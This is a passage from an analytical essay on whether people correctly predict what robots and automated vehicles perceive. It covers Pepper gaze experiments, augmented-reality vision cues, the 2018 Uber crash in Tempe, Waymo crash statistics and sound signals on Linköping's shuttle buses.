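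Thellman and Ziemke conclude that telling people about a robot's senses might not help much, but their data don't show this. People who read about the senses did better by 19 points, and the 95% interval implied by the counts runs from about 4 points worse to 41 points better. The experiment was too small to determine whether the information helped, since detecting a true difference of 19 points four times out of five would take about 110 glances in each group, roughly three times as many as they had. The blackout result is also weak evidence, because it is the strongest of three comparisons and would narrowly miss significance after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

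The instructions were also unusually demanding because they described, one after another, three robots that had different senses but all looked like Pepper. Someone reading a leaflet about the only robot in her workplace has an easier task.

This experiment also allows a rough check on the hearing result. In the noisy scene, a glance was correct if the viewer expected the robot to learn nothing from the sounds. If the 36 glances of the people who read nothing were split evenly across the three scenes, and the first two scenes went as they had in the first experiment, then about 2 of 12 and 5 of 12 glances in those scenes were correct. Around 9 of the 12 in the noisy scene must then have been correct too. That suggests that most people did not expect the robot to use the sounds, and that "left" was not a mistake. This isn't conclusive, because the numbers are small and these viewers had already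 watched two other scenes. But it is reason enough not to rely on the eight glances as evidence that people think robots have human hearing.

### How far to trust a glance

On a typical trial, only 38% of participants looked at either arm in time. Nobody knows what the rest expected, and they may have differed from those who looked. Someone who is unsure what the robot will do might well look at neither arm, so the results may understate how unsure people are.

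The method has had problems with human characters as well. Thellman and Ziemke borrowed it from research on toddlers, including a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues that many researchers took as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated that study with 160 toddlers and found no evidence that they anticipated the action at all. Two of the original researchers took part. Adults did little better in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* (Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy, 2019), which showed them films of a woman looking for chocolate. Of the 217 people tested, only 125 provided usable data. In the films modelled on Southgate's, their first glances were divided between the two possible places as chance would predict.

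More recent evidence gives the method more support. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, pooled data from many laboratories and found that the glances of 703 adults differed depending on whether a character knew something or not. They left true and false beliefs for later work. In the practice trials of the robot experiments, 32 of 34 glances went to the arm that a robot able to see the ball would use. Glances therefore seem to show what people expect in simple cases, but it is less certain that they do so for false beliefs.

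No direct replication of the robot experiments seems to have appeared. The simplest improvement would be to ask people which basket the robot will choose, which would produce 30 answers from 30 people. In their 2019 paper, Thellman and Ziemke cited a large analysis of studies of children, which found that the wording of the question made no significant difference to the children's success.

The participants were young, with average ages between 24 and 26, and they saw one model of robot on a screen. Thellman and Ziemke defend generalising from this by pointing to the same analysis of children, in which it hardly mattered whether the character was a puppet, a drawing or a real person. This only partly supports their case, because a child can assume that a puppet in a story sees what a person would see, while these viewers had to work out whether the robot did. The Pepper in the videos had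 no working vision, so the experimenters decided what it "saw". The first experiment therefore shows what people assume, but it supports the conclusion that they are wrong only if some real robot has senses that violate the assumption.

### Crediting a robot with seeing through a trick

People can also misjudge what a robot believes about them. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf (2023) distinguish first-order beliefs, which are about things such as balls and cups, from second-order beliefs, which are about other minds. They argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and have no working theory of mind. A person who expects a robot to know that she is teasing it is therefore likely to be wrong.

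In an online study, they showed a different group of 155 people a video in which a man or woman distracted Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same study in more detail, and reports that 19% predicted that the robot would find the ball. The researchers take this as a sign that these people thought the robot had realised what was going on.

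That is one explanation, but a participant might also have thought that Pepper has a camera in the back of its head, or simply named the cup with the ball under it. In the blackout experiment, 2 of 13 glances suggested that the participant expected the robot to know about a move it could not have seen by human standards, even though there was no trick to see through. Some of the 19% may have made a first-order mistake about the robot's senses.

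Still, people who had expected the robot to find the ball were later less willing than other participants to accept its unfair offers in a game about dividing resources. When asked directly, though, they did not rate its ability to reason about other minds any differently. Seeing the robot find the ball changed what people said about the robot but not how they played. A questionnaire about a robot's mind may therefore not predict well how people will treat it. The link between people's predictions and how they played is a correlation, which could reflect differences between the people who made each prediction.

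### Showing people what a robot can see

An experiment with a real Pepper in the room gives better evidence that people overestimate a robot's senses. Humans can see more than 180 degrees from side to side, while Pepper's camera covers about 54. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) asked 41 people aged 18 to 30 to put together a toy aeroplane with parts and tools from a table in front of the robot. Participants asked Pepper for each item they thought it could see and said they would fetch the others themselves.

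Without any help, participants were right 66% of the time. Pepper could see two or three of the four items, so someone who assumed that it could see the whole table would have been right about 63% of the time. The result would be expected if most people assumed that the robot's field of view was similar to their own, although guessing could explain part of it.

Wang and colleagues tested four ways of showing the limits of Pepper's sight, using headsets that added virtual objects to what participants saw. Blocks on the table marking the edges of what Pepper could see raised accuracy to 95%. Making its eyes look more deeply set, so that the sockets seemed to block its view at the right angle, raised accuracy to 85%, and a manufacturer could build this into the robot. Blocks beside its eyes helped little (71%). With panels running from its eyes to the table, accuracy reached 81%, but some participants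 thought the panels were beams lighting up what the robot could see, and so gave the opposite of the correct answer.

Each person made only one judgment with each design, so the 95% is 19 people out of 20. The table blocks also always came in the last round, after people had practiced, though nobody had told them whether they were right. The advantage of the table blocks over no help is still large. People were about equally confident throughout, averaging 5.7 out of 7 with no help and 5.9 with the table blocks. Someone who misjudges what a robot can see is therefore unlikely to notice that she needs to check, so the robot's designer has to give her the information without waiting for her to ask.

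All four designs show what the robot could see, but not what it has detected. A camera can point straight at a screwdriver that the software fails to recognise. A robot could show what it has detected by turning its head towards each thing before acting on it. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some guidance on timing in *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*. They used an on-screen robot with a camera for a head, and measured reaction times to tell whether people spontaneously took its point of view. They recommend that the robot signal no more than 600 milliseconds before it acts, and that the action match the signal more than 90% of the time. Whether this also improves people's predictions remains to be tested.

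A robot could also say what it has detected. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) suggests this for future work, particularly for human-looking robots that people may overestimate. "I can't see a cup" is easier to use than the general descriptions of the robot's abilities in the fourth curtain experiment, because the listener doesn't have to work out whether the robot can see the cup in front of her.

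Watching the robot for a while should also help, if its behaviour shows what it has sensed. The curtain videos were ideal for this because the robot answered a question about the ball on every trial. A hospital could do something similar by letting staff put objects in a delivery robot's way and see which ones it stops for. A pedestrian at a crossing has no chance to learn about an unfamiliar car in this way.

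## Automated vehicles in traffic: what observation adds

In January 2020, a small self-driving bus began carrying passengers around the Linköping University campus. In ELLIIT's *Robots becoming part of everyday life*, Ziemke asks how a cyclist, a child or an older person perceives such a bus, and whether they expect it to see them and stop even though they can't make eye contact with a driver. The bus moved at walking pace, so a wrong guess would probably do little harm. But the plan was to run it off campus and eventually at higher speeds, where it would need more room to stop.

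### What people expect of the bus

In *Will It Yield*, Thellman, Marsja and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of pedestrians and cyclists crossing paths with an automated shuttle bus. Participants took the point of view of the pedestrian or cyclist and judged whether the bus would stop safely in front of them, then reported whether it had done what they expected. They expected it to brake safely in about two thirds of the encounters, more often for pedestrians than for cyclists. They tended to underestimate the bus's ability to give way safely.

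Unlike the ratings of a pictured driverless car, these predictions could turn out wrong. The errors tended to come from expecting too little of the bus. The perceptual belief problem might suggest the opposite, since someone who assumed that the bus noticed whatever a human driver would notice should, if anything, have expected too much of it. But the question doesn't show why a participant said that the bus would not stop. They may have thought that it hadn't seen the cyclist, that it brakes late, or that nobody had programmed it to give way. And even if participants generally expected too little, a few may have expected too much, and those are the people at risk.

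It can be sensible to expect little of an automated shuttle. TØI, Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, observed shuttles at five sites in Oslo and concluded that they failed to give way properly in a relatively high number of encounters, though apparently no more often than ordinary drivers.

Many people on the street let the shuttle go first, so they don't need to know what it has detected. In the field surveys reported in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, pedestrians and cyclists in Oslo and Kongsberg tended to yield to the shuttles. *Stopping Aside*, a video study of a shuttle in Switzerland, describes how pedestrians step to the side, stop and wait for it to pass.

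### The crash in Tempe

Ziemke's 2020 article cites, through a report in WIRED, a crash in which nobody gave way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

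| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Staying still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
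| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her early enough for the car to stop. Even within Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 44 mph could have stopped in about 41 metres. This one was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected her, and still a little under 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact.

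The system failed to predict where she would go. It assigned goals to the objects it detected according to their type. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever her classification changed, the system also discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its method crudely resembled Dennett's recipe, and it got her goal wrong because it misclassified her.

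The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed it to hold off braking for a second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried about false alarms. If full braking could no longer avoid a crash after that second, the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

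The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The case supports Ziemke's premise that a machine can share a street with people without making sense of it as they do, since a driver who looked up would have seen a woman crossing the road.

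The car misinterpreted the woman, but the case doesn't show whether she misunderstood the car. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see it, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that can severely affect perception and judgment, and the video shows her looking towards the car only about a second before impact. Even if she did expect it to brake, she may have been relying on the person in the driver's seat.

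### Movements that people misread

Video of ordinary traffic provides better evidence of people misreading vehicles. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, worked with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. A car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

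A human driver who has been waved on and still stops for 11 seconds is insisting that the family go first. The family mistakenly took the car's stop as a similar offer, but the car's later movement showed that they couldn't rely on it. The video doesn't show whether they believed the car had seen them wave or were waving at someone they took to be the driver.

Self-driving cars have trouble with timing at American four-way junctions, where the first car to arrive should go first. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, published in 2026, Brown says that they pull up, stop and then take a very long time to decide. When one moves, it sometimes starts at the same moment as another car and stops again, leaving the other driver unsure whether it is going. Human drivers treat a slight roll forward or a slight slowing as a sign of what a car will do next and act on it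 within a fraction of a second, so they presumably take a long pause as an invitation to go.

Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan, of Linköping University, adds that interaction between people has no "time-out mode". When a vehicle stops, other people on the road have to interpret the stop, and their interpretations can cause new problems, though an engineer may regard stopping as the neutral choice when the software is uncertain.

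Pelikan spent two and a half years filming the Linköping buses. *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction* (Pelikan and Jung, 2023) describes how the buses follow a programmed route and cannot steer around anything. When a cyclist comes too close, the bus brakes, sometimes hard, where a human driver would brake less or not at all. People misjudge how much space the bus needs. Cyclists pass it at a distance that would be fine with an ordinary bus, and the bus gives no sign that they are too close until it brakes.

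The safety driver on board does know what is coming. In one recording he looks at approaching cyclists and says, in Swedish, "let's see how he reacts to these here", where "he" is the bus. He shifts his weight and announces the braking just as it starts. A passing cyclist says, "oh my god, really". The driver talks about the bus as an agent, though this may be only a habit of speech, and he predicts it accurately because he has ridden it many times. This is close to what Ziemke recommends, which is to expect the machine to react as an agent does but not to assume it shares a human driver's sense of how close is too close.

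Pelikan and Jung deliberately study visible actions rather than internal states. Their method can show that people misread a movement and when they do so, but not which belief about the vehicle was wrong, or whether a belief was involved at all. It also can't show how often people misread movements, since those who upload videos of self-driving cars have reason to choose the awkward moments. Pelikan and Jung make no claim about frequency.

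The cars have also changed since 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the taxis run by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, have started to drive more like humans. One made an illegal U-turn opposite two police officers who were discussing this change. More human-like driving may reduce the hesitation that Brown describes, but it could also lead people to expect a human driver's understanding in situations where the car lacks it.

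### Can a car be safe if people misread it?

Petrovych and colleagues wrote in 2018 that automated cars will benefit traffic overall only if all road users can understand them about as well as they understand cars with human drivers. The obvious reply is that a car can keep people safe by anticipating what they will do and giving way, so the car must understand people even if they don't understand it. Petrovych and colleagues themselves noted that automated cars in cities prioritize avoiding collisions over showing their intentions clearly.

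Crash data now strongly support that reply. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

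Only one of the 64 crashes, though, involved a pedestrian and only three involved cyclists, the people Ziemke's question is about. The 95% intervals for the comparison with human drivers are therefore wide, running from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more, and from 62% fewer cyclist crashes to well over three times as many.

Waymo has published figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. These figures extend the approach of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The table compares the number of crashes with a reported injury with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

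| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The expected number of crashes depends heavily on the choice of comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for the streets its cars use and for crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues, who made neither adjustment, use 1.27. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, about a tenth of the first figure and about half of the second.

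If misreading were causing crashes, it should show up in rear-end collisions, because a driver who doesn't expect the car in front to stop will run into it. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and have the smallest reduction in the table. In the IIHS data, Waymo's car was hit from behind in 13 of 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles. But any careful driver would be expected to show a smaller reduction in these crashes, since they can avoid hitting the car in front but have little control over the car behind. Waymo's cars were still hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers' cars, although the interval just includes no difference. There is no sign here that puzzling stops have made rear-end crashes more common than they are among human drivers.

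So automated cars can improve safety even if people understand them less well than they understand human drivers. Crash rates were lower during the years these statistics cover, even though people jumped back from self-driving cars and waited behind them in confusion.

The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that understanding automated vehicles would prevent some of the remaining harm. At walking pace a bus can stop almost at once, but at 50 km/h it needs about 14 metres even if it brakes as hard as Uber's system was allowed to. Someone who steps out closer than that has to rely on her own prediction of what the bus will do. Crash counts also miss some of the consequences of people misreading a vehicle. They would not include the family on the kerb, and Waymo's exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits someone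 else.

Some of the safety may also come from how people outside the cars behave. When a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five rides in Waymo's cars, pedestrians and drivers kept their distance, apparently unsure what the cars would do. If people do this because they don't trust the cars, crash rates could rise as they relax. The surveys in Oslo hint at this, since they found cyclists becoming less considerate towards the shuttle over time, although TØI found aggressive or ignorant behaviour uncommon and saw no trend in it. Waymo's record shows no such rise in crash rates so far. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies put its crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers.

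The reply also works only for vehicles that anticipate people well. Uber's car in Tempe did not, and other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage to check whether theirs do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the result as holding "on a limited scale". The study did not cover freeways, and nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, so fewer people could have been hurt. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

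### Lights, bells and braking

Designers who want people to understand a vehicle can add a signal, such as a light, a display or a sound, or make its movements easier to read. The case for adding a signal starts from the communication people lose when there is no driver. Researchers who filmed traffic around an early Swiss shuttle for *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* saw drivers gesture and nod through their windscreens to settle who would go next.

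In Stockholm University's *He wants to help self-driving vehicles and road users understand each other*, Brown doubts that new lights and sounds are the answer, because they may give people too much to keep track of. Movement needs no new code, and Brown (2024) argues in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that elements of movement can be combined to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. Slowing down also has an advantage over a display signalling that the car will stop, because a car that has slowed is already less dangerous.

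*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), whose title gives the broad result, varied both the car's movement and its display. A car approached at 50 km/h from 80 metres away and either kept going or gave way, sometimes with a display. Flashing pedestrian icons meant that it would yield, and a flashing icon for an automated vehicle meant that it would not. The second icon illustrates Brown's worry, since pedestrians would be unlikely to guess that a symbol for "automated vehicle" means the car won't stop for them. Because the display always agreed with the movement, the experiment can't show which one people would believe if they conflicted.

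A car's movement can also mislead pedestrians. The SUV in Tempe had already begun to slow very slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because its route turned right at the next junction. The change was probably too small for anyone to notice, but a larger one would have looked just like giving way. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down still has to work out whether it is slowing for her. She can't tell from a flashing pedestrian icon either if someone else is standing at the same crossing.

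A sign on the Linköping buses reading "I can brake hard" did not keep people far enough away to stop the buses from braking. Pelikan and Jung then tried 12 sounds in live traffic, played through a speaker taped to the front of the bus. Low humming was hard to hear. A jingle, "The Wheels on the Bus", got cyclists to move aside early, but it also made people wave at the bus, and one mother with a child stopped it to ask where it was going. Repeated bells and horns worked best at clearing the way. In one recording, three pedestrians look round at the first rings, take a few steps, and keep moving as the ringing becomes more urgent, until the bus can pass.

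These tests had no comparison group, and the sounds were meant to make people move, not to announce what the bus would do. Their advantage is that they took place in real traffic, whereas most studies of signals on automated vehicles use video, virtual reality or closed car parks. But a person decided when to ring. The safety driver with the bell rang again because he could see that the pedestrians had heard him but had not yet moved far enough. A bus that did this by itself would have to recognise both things.
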